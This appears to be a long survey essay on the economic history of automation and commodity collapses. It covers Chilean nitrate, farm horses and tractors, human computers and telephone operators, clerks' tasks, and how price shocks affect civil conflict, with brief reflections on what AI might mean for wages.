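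The two causes also made each other worse. During the Depression, many governments used tariffs and quotas to protect domestic producers, which now included nitrogen producers because of the Haber–Bosch process.

### Santiago and the north after the collapse

The nitrate works were in the northern provinces of Tarapacá and Antofagasta, but the companies' head offices, bankers and merchants were mostly in Santiago and Valparaíso, over a thousand kilometres to the south. Rodríguez-Morales compares what happened to industry in the two regions. She digitised Chilean statistical yearbooks and censuses to build annual figures for up to 24 provinces from 1909 to 1951.

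Her main method is synthetic control. To estimate how northern industry would have developed without the collapse, she uses a weighted mix of other provinces, chosen to match the north closely before 1931. The difference between the north and this mix after that date is the estimated effect. She does the same for Santiago and Valparaíso, and repeats both exercises with 1928 as the starting date, because German synthetic nitrate entered the world market that year.

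Industry around Santiago and Valparaíso grew, with production, wages and the value of industrial assets about three to seven times as high as in the synthetic version. New firms opened and old ones expanded, mostly in existing branches such as chemicals, textiles and metalworking. In the north, the estimates for the scale and efficiency of industry are slightly negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Northern industry became about 7 per cent more concentrated in a few branches. Only food processing and papermaking grew in relative terms, and far too little to employ the miners who had lost their jobs.

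Rodríguez-Morales explains the difference by how easily resources could move. Money, business contacts, managers and engineers could move into textile or chemical manufacturing, and were already in the cities where those factories were growing. The north had mines, equipment that could only extract nitrate, and miners. But people didn't all leave. Copper production rose, and some miners probably moved to the copper mines, where they could use the same skills. As in New Bedford's whaling industry, the money could move but the equipment couldn't, and in Chile they were also in different parts of the country.

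The explanation is plausible, but the figures for the centre are too large for nitrate money alone to explain. As she points out, Chile could afford few imports after 1931, and part of the growth may have come from factories making goods it had previously imported. Santiago and Valparaíso had most of the country's factories and customers, so they would have gained from this even if no nitrate money had moved there. From 1939 a state development corporation also lent to industry. The centre is also hard to match, because no mix of rural provinces looks much like a capital city and its main port. A variant of the method that depends less on a close match before the collapse halves the estimated effect on the scale of industry there.

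Rodríguez-Morales doesn't trace money from particular nitrate companies into particular factories. Much of the industry's capital was British or American, and investors who recovered any of it had no special reason to put it into Chilean factories.

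## Farm horses and the tractor

Some of Chile's nitrate miners could take their skills to the copper mines, and working horses had similarly changed jobs throughout the nineteenth century. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on what horses suggest about human work, reports that 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, just before the railway opened, and only one did by 1833. But horses still had to carry the trains' passengers and freight to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

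The internal combustion engine ended this pattern. Cars and lorries replaced horses in towns, and tractors replaced them on farms. In this case, cheap pulling power displaced a worker that somebody else owned, fed and could sell.

### Horses and tractors, 1910 to 1960

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell to fewer than 3 million in 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). The number of tractors reached about 1 million in 1929 and passed 4.5 million by 1960. The table gives the paper's estimates of pulling power on farms, in millions of horsepower.

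| Year | Animals | Tractors | Tractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 19.5 | very little | – |
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% |

Farmers used more pulling power as it got cheaper, just as British households used more light when light got cheaper. The total pulling power used on farms rose more than fourfold in fifty years, on roughly the same area of cropland, while the power that animals supplied fell by 85 per cent.

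The date when tractors overtook horses depends on the measure. Tractors did not outnumber horses and mules until 1954, according to Oppold (2025), but they supplied most of the pulling power by 1940. New investment shifted earliest. From the mid-1920s, except in the worst years of the Depression, horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the power that farmers were adding, so a count of animals in 1930 would have made the horse's position look much safer than it was.

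Prices were also an early sign. The inflation-adjusted price of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Tractors were getting cheaper too, and in January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of his Fordson from $625 to $395. The cut hurt his competitors. Of the 186 tractor makers in the United States in 1921, about two-thirds had left the business by 1924.

### When a horse is worth keeping

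A farmer keeps a horse only while its work is worth more than its upkeep, which includes feed, shelter, veterinary care and the time spent looking after it. Suppose a horse does work worth $100 a year and costs $80 a year to keep. The surplus is $20 a year, so a buyer would pay at most $200 for a horse with ten working years left. If cheap tractors reduce the value of its work by 10 per cent, the surplus halves, and so does the horse's price. A 20 per cent fall leaves the horse worth only its meat and hide. Land rent responds to the price of wheat in the same way.

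This is why horses could lose half their value by 1925 while most of them went on working. Breeders stopped much sooner than users did, because a breeder also has to recover the cost of raising a colt to working age. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10 per cent fall in the price of a grown horse relative to that cost reduced the number of colts, relative to all horses, by 7 to 9 per cent. By the mid-1920s the main breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) as ten years earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture reported that breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the population.

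The average age of the animals at work rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935. Relatively few went to slaughter before the late 1940s, partly because farmers were fond of them. Their number fell mainly because few new animals replaced the old ones, as happened with workers in English bootmaking.

### Why replacement took decades

A farmer who bought a tractor still needed horses until tractors could do every job. Early tractors could plough but were too big and clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could do this. Rubber tyres, which one maker introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. In 1940, 53 per cent of farms had animals but no tractor, 19 per cent had both, and less than 5 per cent had only a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode judge that most farms could do without horses by the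 early 1940s.

The tractor also made horses cheaper to buy and feed, so they stayed competitive for longer. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, barely one farm in a hundred had a tractor in 1925, but the price of horses there had already halved in five years because northern farms and cities needed fewer horses. Tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took as trade-ins to the South to keep them off the local market.

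Cheap horses delayed the switch to tractors but didn't prevent it, because tractors kept improving. Besides feed, horses took up the farmer's time, which did not get cheaper, and wages rose in the 1940s. The Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving 760 million hours a year in the care of animals and 940 million in the fields.

That saving also meant less work for people. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had eliminated at least 956,000 farms and the equivalent of 1.7 million farm workers, or 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. The figures are rough because tractors spread alongside new harvesting machines after 1944, and dividing the savings between them is partly guesswork.

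### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Economists often answer fears that machines will replace workers with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if a machine is better at everything, it makes economic sense to use it where its advantage is largest and leave the rest to people. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who argued in 2015 that this principle "strongly suggests" most workers will still have useful tasks.

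The example of a horse and a tractor comes from the essay, and the prices are added here. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while the tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor ploughs five times as much as the horse but hauls ten times as much, so the horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing.

1. A farmer has 3 acres to plough each day and hires out any spare capacity for hauling. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor saves a fifth of its day and can haul another 10 ton-miles.
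2. A tractor costs $2 a day to own and run, and anyone can buy one. Competition therefore brings the price of hauling down to 4 cents a ton-mile, which just covers that cost.
3. The extra 10 ton-miles earn 40 cents, so the horse's work is worth 40 cents a day.
4. If the horse's upkeep is 30 cents, the farmer keeps it. If it is 50 cents, he loses 10 cents a day by keeping it.

The example leaves out the driver's wages, which would make the horse look worse. Comparative advantage correctly identifies the horse's best job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. The horse saves a fifth of a tractor's day, so its pay can't rise above 40 cents while anyone can get more tractors at $2 a day. If tractors were scarce, that saving would be worth more.

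### The land that had grown feed

A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Feed for horses and mules took 93 million acres in 1915, more than a quarter of the cropland Americans harvested. That area fell to 65 million acres by 1930 and 5 million by 1960. Farm horses and mules also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture around 1910, most of which later went to cattle. Olmstead and Rhode write that the freed land "almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices" and added to the pressure for government farm programmes between the wars.

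They don't estimate the size of the effect, but their acreage figures suggest it was moderate before 1930. In 1915, about 265 million acres grew crops for purposes other than feeding horses, so the 28 million acres released by 1930 added roughly a tenth. The American population grew by about a fifth over the same period. The worst fall in farm prices, in 1920–21, also came too early for released land to explain it, when farms still had nearly all their horses and European agriculture was recovering from the war. The released land probably pushed low prices lower and kept them low for longer, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the farm crisis.

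Tractors were only partly responsible. Of the 28 million acres, 12 million had fed horses in towns and mines, and cars, lorries and other machines replaced those horses. Farmers who had sold hay and oats to city stables lost those customers. Any effect on food prices reached every farmer, including those who still ploughed with horses.

### The comparison with people

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, compared workers with horses several times. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people's role in production would shrink as the role of farm horses had. His argument has five steps:

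1. For decades, machines took over some of the horse's tasks while total demand for horses grew. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), put the growth in American horses and mules between 1840 and 1900 at sixfold.
2. Then came an engine that could eventually do nearly all of the horse's work.
3. Earlier machines replaced human muscle, and people moved into work that required thought.
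4. Computers take over mental work too, starting with simple tasks and going on to harder ones. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes Leontief making this point in 1982.
5. Human labour will therefore stop being the most important factor of production.

The history in the first three steps is sound enough. The conclusion depends on the fourth step, and on whether computers become as general a substitute for people as engines were for horses. Leontief was at least too early, since American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 but has mostly been far lower since. But the past success of human labour doesn't prove him wrong, because horses had an equally good record until about 1910.

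Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also warned against taking comfort from rising output per worker. If a district harvests 10,000 tons with 1,000 horses, it gets 10 tons per horse. If tractors replace 900 of the horses and the harvest stays the same, the apparent productivity of horses rises tenfold, to 100 tons per horse.

England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million in 1924. In a passage reproduced on Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007) interprets this as a reply to economists who rely too heavily on comparative advantage.

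Most wages in rich countries are many times the cost of food, so pay could fall a long way before it reached Clark's limit, though the fall would do great harm well before then. People are also worse placed than horses in one respect, because they bear the loss themselves when their work loses its value. When a horse lost its value, the loss fell on a farmer, who might have gained more from his tractor.

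### Objections about wages

*What about the horses*, an essay defending the value of human labour, argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by about the same factor at every task, whereas AI systems are far ahead of people at some tasks and much less so at others, so people can specialise. This is the weakest of the objections, because tractors were far from perfect substitutes for decades, which delayed the horse's replacement but did not prevent it. One reader replied that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes. If that is right, the supply of AI workers could limit pay as the supply of tractors does in the example above.

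The essay's point about tools is better. A farmer can drive a tractor and produce far more with it, while a horse can't. People can also retrain for new kinds of work, whereas horses could only pull and carry. Both advantages support wages as long as some part of the work still needs a person. But *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which wages fall sharply once automation passes a threshold, even though people still have some tasks.

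Brynjolfsson and McAfee put most weight on the demand for work that people want other people to do, such as teaching, therapy, sport and hospitality. Similarly, people still want horses for riding, which a tractor can't provide. The United States had 5.3 million horses in 1999, almost all for recreation, but that was less than a fifth of the number around 1920. Demand for human company is surely much broader than demand for riding, but nobody knows whether it could employ most of the workforce at good wages.

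People also buy things, and the owners of AI systems will have more money to spend. That spending raises wages only if it goes to things people make or do. Cheap food and transport left Americans with more money to spend, but they spent little of it on work horses could do.

### Objections about income and political power

Unlike horses, people can own machines, and dividends can replace a lost wage. But dividends don't make a person's work more valuable, and they go only to owners. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has generally owned little more than 5 per cent of all wealth. They suggest spreading ownership more widely, as Alaska does with part of its oil revenue. Each eligible Alaska resident received $1,884 in 2014.

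Leontief himself wrote in 1979 that people differ from horses because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and make up the lost income. Such taxes and benefits would protect incomes even if wages fell. Voters could also ban machines from certain jobs, which would support wages in those jobs at the buyers' expense.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people, unlike horses, can revolt. But neither voting nor revolt helps much if the losers already have little power, as the handloom weavers and the Luddites found.

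## Human computers, clerks and telephone operators

Tractors replaced muscle power, and from the late nineteenth century other machines took over routine mental work such as adding columns of figures, connecting telephone calls and keeping ledgers. This is the closest precedent for machine cognitive work. The records for telephone operators are good enough to trace the same women from one census to the next and see how losing the work affected them.

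### The price of a calculation

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, priced calculations instead of the machines that did them, much as he had priced light. His unit is about one second of pencil-and-paper arithmetic by someone who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. A million units therefore took a clerk 278 hours. The table gives the typical cost of a million units, in 2006 dollars and in the working time needed to earn that cost at the wages of the day.

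| Period | Cost | Working time needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $458 | 278 hours |
| Late 19th century | $146 | 53 hours |
| 1900–39 | $92 | 31 hours |
| 1940s | $26 | 3 hours |
| 1950s | 76 cents | 4 minutes |
| 1960s | 3 cents | 10 seconds |
| 1970s | 0.06 cents | 0.14 seconds |

(Nordhaus's article prints $76.40 for the 1950s, but the rates of decline he gives imply 76 cents.)

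Mechanical calculators helped only modestly. In 1909 Burroughs, which made them, reported that a clerk on $8 a week needed nine minutes to add a long column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with its machine. Manufacturers built about 780,000 calculating machines in the 1910s, up from 6,700 in the 1890s. But even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. The champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, and the operator took 120.

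Nordhaus's statistical tests date the break in the trend to about 1944, when engineers were building the first electronic computers. The cost of calculation fell by about 36 per cent a year in the decade after 1945, and by more than half every year from 1985 to 1995. By 2006 it was roughly seven trillion times lower than the cost of working by hand. The data from before 1945 are crude, and estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, but this uncertainty is tiny compared with the total fall in cost.

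Computing power grew even faster than its price fell. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available for each hour Americans worked rose from 0.001 units in 1900 to about a trillion in 2005, a million billion times as much. The price fell by a factor of nearly a trillion over the same period, so spending per hour worked must have risen roughly a thousandfold. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, although much of that computing power sits idle at any moment.

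Cheaper computing was slow to affect the wider economy. In 1945 computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1 per cent of the American capital stock, so even a rapid fall in their price saved businesses little. By 2000 the share was 2.3 per cent.

### People who calculated for a living

Before 1945 a "computer" was usually a person. The historian David Alan Grier tells the story of these workers in *When Computers Were Human*. His lecture abstract in PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society* dates the first human computers to the return of Halley's Comet in 1758. Astronomers split a long calculation into simple sums and shared them among a team.

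Most early human computers were young men. In the late nineteenth century some scientists realised that women would cost less, and the Harvard Observatory assembled an all-female team. Grier told Smithsonian Magazine that employers could pay women less than half of what men got. One scientist measured computing time in "girl hours", according to *Before computers, there were these humans*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of Grier's book.

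Since the price of calculation fell so little before the 1940s, some of the largest teams of human computers were formed shortly before machines replaced them. In 1938 the Works Progress Administration set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. It employed nearly 450 computers at its peak and was the largest computing organisation in the United States, according to Rankin's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) reports that its mathematical director, Gertrude Blanch, had a doctorate from Cornell but had never worked as a mathematician. Some of the staff had mastered only addition. The Works Progress Administration was a government job-creation agency, so it presumably had little reason to buy machines instead of hiring people.

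During the Second World War, 80 women at the University of Pennsylvania calculated the paths of shells for the army. Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?* describes how six of them became the first programmers of the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in 1945. Programming it meant breaking a problem into steps that a machine could follow, and the women already knew how to do that for people. Their other skill, fast and accurate arithmetic, soon lost its market value. Blanch also did well, and later worked as a mathematician for the US Air Force.

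Histories of computing dwell on these success stories, but six out of 80 is a small share. The occupation disappeared within a couple of decades, and much less is known about the human computers who could do arithmetic but not program.

### Telephone exchanges

Telephone operators were far more numerous. To make a call in 1920, most Americans spoke to an operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, report that about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were operators that year. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so many more women held the job at some time, including about 14 per cent of those born around 1900.

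Mechanical switching let callers connect themselves by turning a dial. Inventors had developed it by the early 1890s, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, began adopting it only in the late 1910s and did not finish until 1978. The main reason for the change was that each new subscriber added a possible connection to every existing one, which made large manual exchanges slow and expensive. Labour costs in individual cities had little to do with the timing.

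The company spent two or three years preparing an exchange, but the switch itself took minutes. Neighbouring cities sometimes switched years apart, as Lawrence, Massachusetts, did in 1924 and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences in timing to measure the effect of automation. They dated the switches from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, then used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to compare young women in 261 small and medium-sized cities that had switched with those in about 2,600 that had not. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched.

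### Incumbents and entrants

Telephone automation affected incumbents, the operators already working when machines took over the job, differently from entrants, the people who would have become operators later.

To follow incumbents, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find women who had changed their names on marriage. They used family trees that genealogists had posted online, and traced more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these women with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, in cities that switched and cities that didn't. Ten years later, operators in the cities that switched had fared worse:

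- They were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, a drop of about a third.
- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on younger women was smaller and less certain.
- Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations typically paid about 5 per cent less.

The last figure uses the typical pay of each occupation, because the census did not ask about wages until 1940, so it misses any pay cuts within an occupation. A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower wages. The other 27, more than a third, were not working.

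Entrants did much better. After a switch, the share of young working women employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5, offsetting most of the loss. The share of all young women who had a job did not change. Women aged 21 to 25 tended to find office work that paid about as well. Those aged 16 to 20 more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 per cent.

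The finding that entrants kept their employment is slightly uncertain. Among all young women, including those who did not work, the share employed as operators fell by only 0.66 percentage points after a switch. The estimated change in employment is close to zero, but with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, it is not quite precise enough to rule out that every lost job meant one more young woman out of work. The growth in other occupations makes that unlikely.

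Other work grew for reasons that had little to do with cheap telephone calls. AT&T usually raised its rates after switching to the new equipment, citing its cost, so callers had no savings to spend on other things. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers created new jobs for young women who would otherwise have worked for the telephone company. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had never employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in wages, but their wage data are too imprecise to exclude a change of 10 per cent.

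This recovery depended on local conditions. Employment fell after a switch in cities where the Great Depression was most severe, and the adjustment was also worse in manufacturing cities, where most jobs went to men. Young white women also had more choice of work than most. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, and many offices and shops also turned Black women away.

### Bookkeepers and stock clerks

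Telephone switching replaced nearly all of a junior operator's job, but computers usually take over only some of a clerk's tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks go. By expertise they mean the ability to do a task that most people can't do without training. Their model works like this:

1. Tasks range from easy to hard. Someone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the reverse.
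2. Each occupation bundles several tasks together, and every worker in it has to do all the ones that machines can't.
3. If a machine takes over the hard tasks, more people can do what remains. They enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls.
4. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones. Their scarce skill produces more, so pay rises, but fewer people can do the typical work and employment falls.

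Accounting clerks and stock clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Accounting clerks lost the easier parts of their job, recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, but still solved problems and made decisions. Stock clerks lost the harder parts of theirs, calculating prices and compiling inventories, and were left with counting, weighing and shelving. The figures below are for the United States, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

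| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock clerks, jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Stock clerks, pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Stock clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 and about a third less in 2018.

The model explains the stock clerks well. The growth of warehouses and online shopping must have created many of the new jobs, but higher demand alone should have raised pay. Pay fell instead, which suggests that the work had opened up to many more people.

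The fourth step is questionable for accounting clerks. A clerk who could already solve the hard problems can still solve them after software takes over the easy entries, so it isn't obvious why fewer people should qualify. A simpler explanation is that each clerk can now handle more accounts and businesses don't need many more handled. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assuming that demand is elastic, but concede that it is plausible. But weak demand would normally hold pay down, so the rise in pay still suggests that the remaining work is harder.

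They also tested the idea on 303 occupations. To measure expertise, they scored the words in official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. Rare words that belong to one field, such as "luminance", count as expert, and common words such as "colour" do not. They worked out which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. In occupations that lost expert tasks, pay generally fell and employment rose relative to others. The opposite happened in occupations that lost easy tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

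The measure is ingenious but rough. It ranks dental assistants above computer scientists, and it works badly for managers, whose official task descriptions include vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Errors like these matter less for changes over time than for comparisons between occupations. Reassuringly, though, the scores predict pay fairly well even among workers with similar education.

Autor and Thompson compare occupations rather than follow individual workers. Few accounting clerks in 2018 had held the job in 1980, so the 39 per cent rise doesn't show that the 1980 clerks did well. Some may have left because they could do only the part of the job that computers took over.

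### What made the change mild or harsh

Automating telephone switching took sixty years across the country but only a few minutes in each exchange, so a slow national transition can still be sudden for the person who loses a job. The two or three years of preparation helped, because so many operators left anyway. If 40 per cent leave each year and the company hires no permanent replacements, 36 per cent of the original staff remain after two years and 22 per cent after three, so most job losses could happen without dismissals. But women who saw the job as a career were the least likely to leave, which helps to explain why older operators suffered most.

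The availability of other work mattered at least as much as the pace of automation. In 1900 about a fifth of American women working outside farming had white-collar jobs, and by 1950 nearly half did. A girl who could not become an operator in 1930 could learn to type, whereas the daughters of hand spinners in English villages had found little other work nearby. The growth in office work probably also kept many clerks from losing their jobs to the adding machine, which made them several times faster at sums.

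Whether experience kept its value depended on which part of the job machines took over. After exchanges switched to dialling, operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies, which required more training. Women aged 16 to 25 made up 69 per cent of telephone-company operators in 1920 and 28 per cent in 1940. So automation closed the occupation to beginners while some of the most experienced women stayed on, though many others lost their careers. Recent evidence on AI also suggests that beginners are losing openings.

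Stock clerks' skill in calculating prices and compiling inventories lost its value between 1980 and 2018, because by 2018 a newcomer with a scanner could do the job almost as well as an experienced clerk. The number of stock clerks nearly tripled over the same period, so this loss would not have been visible in employment figures alone.

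## Do commodity price collapses destabilise governments?

Carlos Ibáñez lost the Chilean presidency in 1931 as income from nitrate and copper collapsed, but Prussian voters did not turn to extremists during a long fall in grain prices. Two cases are too few to show how often a price collapse brings down a government. Economists and political scientists have tested the effects of price collapses across many countries, but they have mostly studied armed conflict.

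Political instability includes more than armed conflict. Researchers usually count a conflict as a civil war when battles between a state and an organised group kill at least 1,000 people in a calendar year. Short of that, people may strike, riot or break machines, as the Luddites did. A government may lose office through an election, a coup or a resignation, or it may survive and change its policies.

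### Three mechanisms that pull in different directions

When the price of a country's main export falls, the people who produce it earn less, so they give up less by joining an armed group or spending the day at a protest. Economists call this the opportunity-cost effect. The government also collects less tax, so it has less money to pay soldiers or buy off opponents. Both effects make conflict more likely. But lower prices also make the treasury less worth capturing and oil pipelines less worth robbing, which makes conflict less likely.

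The balance probably depends on how the product is made. Coffee takes many hands, so a fall in its price mainly cuts wages. Oil takes expensive equipment and few workers, so a fall mainly cuts the income of companies and governments. Dube and Vargas (2008), in a draft of *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, use a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó in which people can either work or steal from those who do. They join armed groups until a fighter takes home as much as a worker. That condition simplifies to:

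S(n) / n = w / (wL + R)

Here n is the number of fighters, S(n) is the total share of output they steal, w is the wage, L is the number of people who could work or fight, and R is the income from capital such as oil wells. Each extra fighter adds less to the stolen share than the one before, so S(n)/n shrinks as n grows.

An invented country has 1,000 people, a wage of $2 a day and $2,000 a day of income from capital. Fighters take a share of all income equal to 0.5 per cent times the square root of their number, and people join them until fighters and workers earn the same. This happens when 100 people fight. A fall in the coffee price that cuts the wage by a fifth raises the number of fighters to about 127, while a fall in the oil price that cuts capital income by a fifth lowers it to 81.

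The model leaves out the army and police. When a government loses its oil income, others may have less reason to try to seize its revenue, but the government may also be less able to stop them. The theory doesn't determine which effect matters more.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia's civil war began in the 1960s and involved left-wing guerrillas, the army and right-wing paramilitary groups. Dube and Vargas used records of violence in about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. They compared how violence changed as world coffee and oil prices moved in places that produced a lot of either commodity and in places that produced little or none.

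The 68 per cent fall in the price of coffee between 1997 and 2003 led to 4 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 7 per cent more paramilitary attacks, 8 per cent more clashes and 6 per cent more casualties in the average coffee municipality, relative to places without coffee. These increases are modest for such a large fall in price. Wages also fell, which fits the opportunity-cost effect, since both guerrillas and paramilitaries recruited rural workers.

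For oil, by contrast, higher prices led to more violence. The oil price rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 13 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality and 27 per cent in the average municipality with a pipeline. Oil taxes had increased municipal budgets, and armed groups took a share. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets.

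In *Resource Curse in Reverse*, Dube and Vargas attribute the fall in the coffee price to rising output in Brazil and Vietnam. Colombia exports enough coffee that its war could have affected the world price, but fighting that disrupted the harvest would have pushed the price up. They also found from satellite images that coffee areas had not planted more coca than other areas, so the drug trade doesn't explain the result. The published version, Dube and Vargas (2013), finds the same pattern in six other farm and natural-resource sectors.

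The method compares regions, so it can't detect anything that affects all of them equally. If lost export revenue had weakened the army everywhere, violence would have risen in coffee and non-coffee municipalities alike, and the comparison would not have shown the increase. The study also concerns the intensity of a war that was already under way, and the fall in coffee prices didn't bring down the government.

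### Tests across countries

Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, compared whole countries, an approach that can in principle detect the effect of lost government revenue. They found that price shocks had no effect on whether a new conflict began, even when the shocks were large and the country was at high risk. Rising prices were weakly associated with shorter and less deadly wars. Their 2011 working paper also found little effect on coups. They suspected that errors and a preference for publishing positive results had distorted earlier research.

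Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, and got a different result for farm products. They disagree about how to combine the prices of a country's exports into one index. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each price by the product's share of exports over several recent years, so the weights changed over time, whereas Ciccone kept the weights fixed.

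Changing weights can move the index even when no price has changed. Suppose a country exports coffee at a price of 100 and cocoa at a price of 200, in equal shares. The index, a weighted geometric average, is 141. If cocoa's share then drops to a fifth, the index falls 19 per cent to 115, though neither price has changed. In practice the weights move more gradually. Cocoa exports might have dropped because of unrest in the cocoa region, in which case the index partly measures the unrest it is supposed to predict.

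With fixed weights, a typical three-year rise in farm prices lowered the yearly risk of a new civil war by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or about 30 per cent of the average risk. In sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, such a rise lowered the risk by about 1.6 points, from an average of 2.6 per cent. With changing weights, the estimates were less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shocks to mineral, metal, oil and gas prices mostly had no clear effect with either set of weights.

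Ciccone's index is better for this question because it excludes changes in quantities. His result is still somewhat fragile. When he used only each country's main farm export instead of a basket, the effect over the full period was no longer statistically significant. The effect is also small in absolute terms. If a price fall has the opposite effect of an equal rise, a drop of about 17 per cent in farm prices raises a country's yearly risk of a new civil war from about 1.8 to about 2.4 per cent.

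Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, reviewed more than 350 quantitative studies and kept the 46 that compared places over time and used price changes that originated outside the area studied. They could convert the results of 37 to a common scale. Averaged over all commodities, prices had no effect on conflict. Higher farm prices reduced it, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people dig by hand, such as gold and river diamonds, increased it. They found no effect for commercial mines, but had only four estimates.

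Part of the disagreement between earlier studies came from lumping together products whose effects cancel out. The oil result is consistent across studies, but the farm result depends on the averaging method. The farm effect is clear if the most precise studies get most of the weight, but if the true effect is allowed to differ from place to place, the estimate is less than half as large and the effect could be zero. That uncertainty comes from studies of regions within countries, whose results vary a lot, whereas the country-level studies agree fairly well.

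The effects also vary in size. Blair and colleagues calculate that the near-tripling of the coffee price between 1993 and 1998 would have cut attacks in coffee areas by about 55 per cent, far more than one would expect from the Colombian results for the later fall. They found no sign of the publication bias that Bazzi and Blattman suspected.

Most of these studies measure what happens within a few years of a price change and don't separate temporary slumps from permanent falls. Blair and colleagues also left out studies of protests and coups. The evidence on states that permanently lose their main source of income still consists mostly of individual cases.

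### The Soviet Union and the oil price

The Soviet Union is the most famous of these cases. Yegor Gaidar, an economist who was Russia's acting prime minister for half of 1992, argued in *Collapse of an Empire* (2007) that cheap oil was central to its end:

1. Collective farms could not feed the growing cities, so the Soviet Union became one of the world's largest grain importers.
2. It paid for the grain mainly with oil, from new Siberian fields and at the high prices of the 1970s.
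3. In September 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped holding back its output to support the price. Oil fell from about $28 a barrel in 1985 to about $14 in 1986.
4. The Soviet leadership could have cut food imports, military spending or cheap supplies to its allies in Eastern Europe. Each choice would have angered people it depended on, so it borrowed abroad instead.
5. By 1989 foreign banks were no longer willing to lend enough. The leadership needed loans from Western governments, and it could not expect them if it used force to hold on to Eastern Europe or the Baltic republics.

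The fifth step is the most valuable part of the argument because it connects a budget problem to a specific political decision. But Gaidar's estimate that the Soviet Union lost $20 billion a year looks too high if it means hard currency. By Western estimates, the country earned only about $15 billion a year in hard currency from oil before the price fell.

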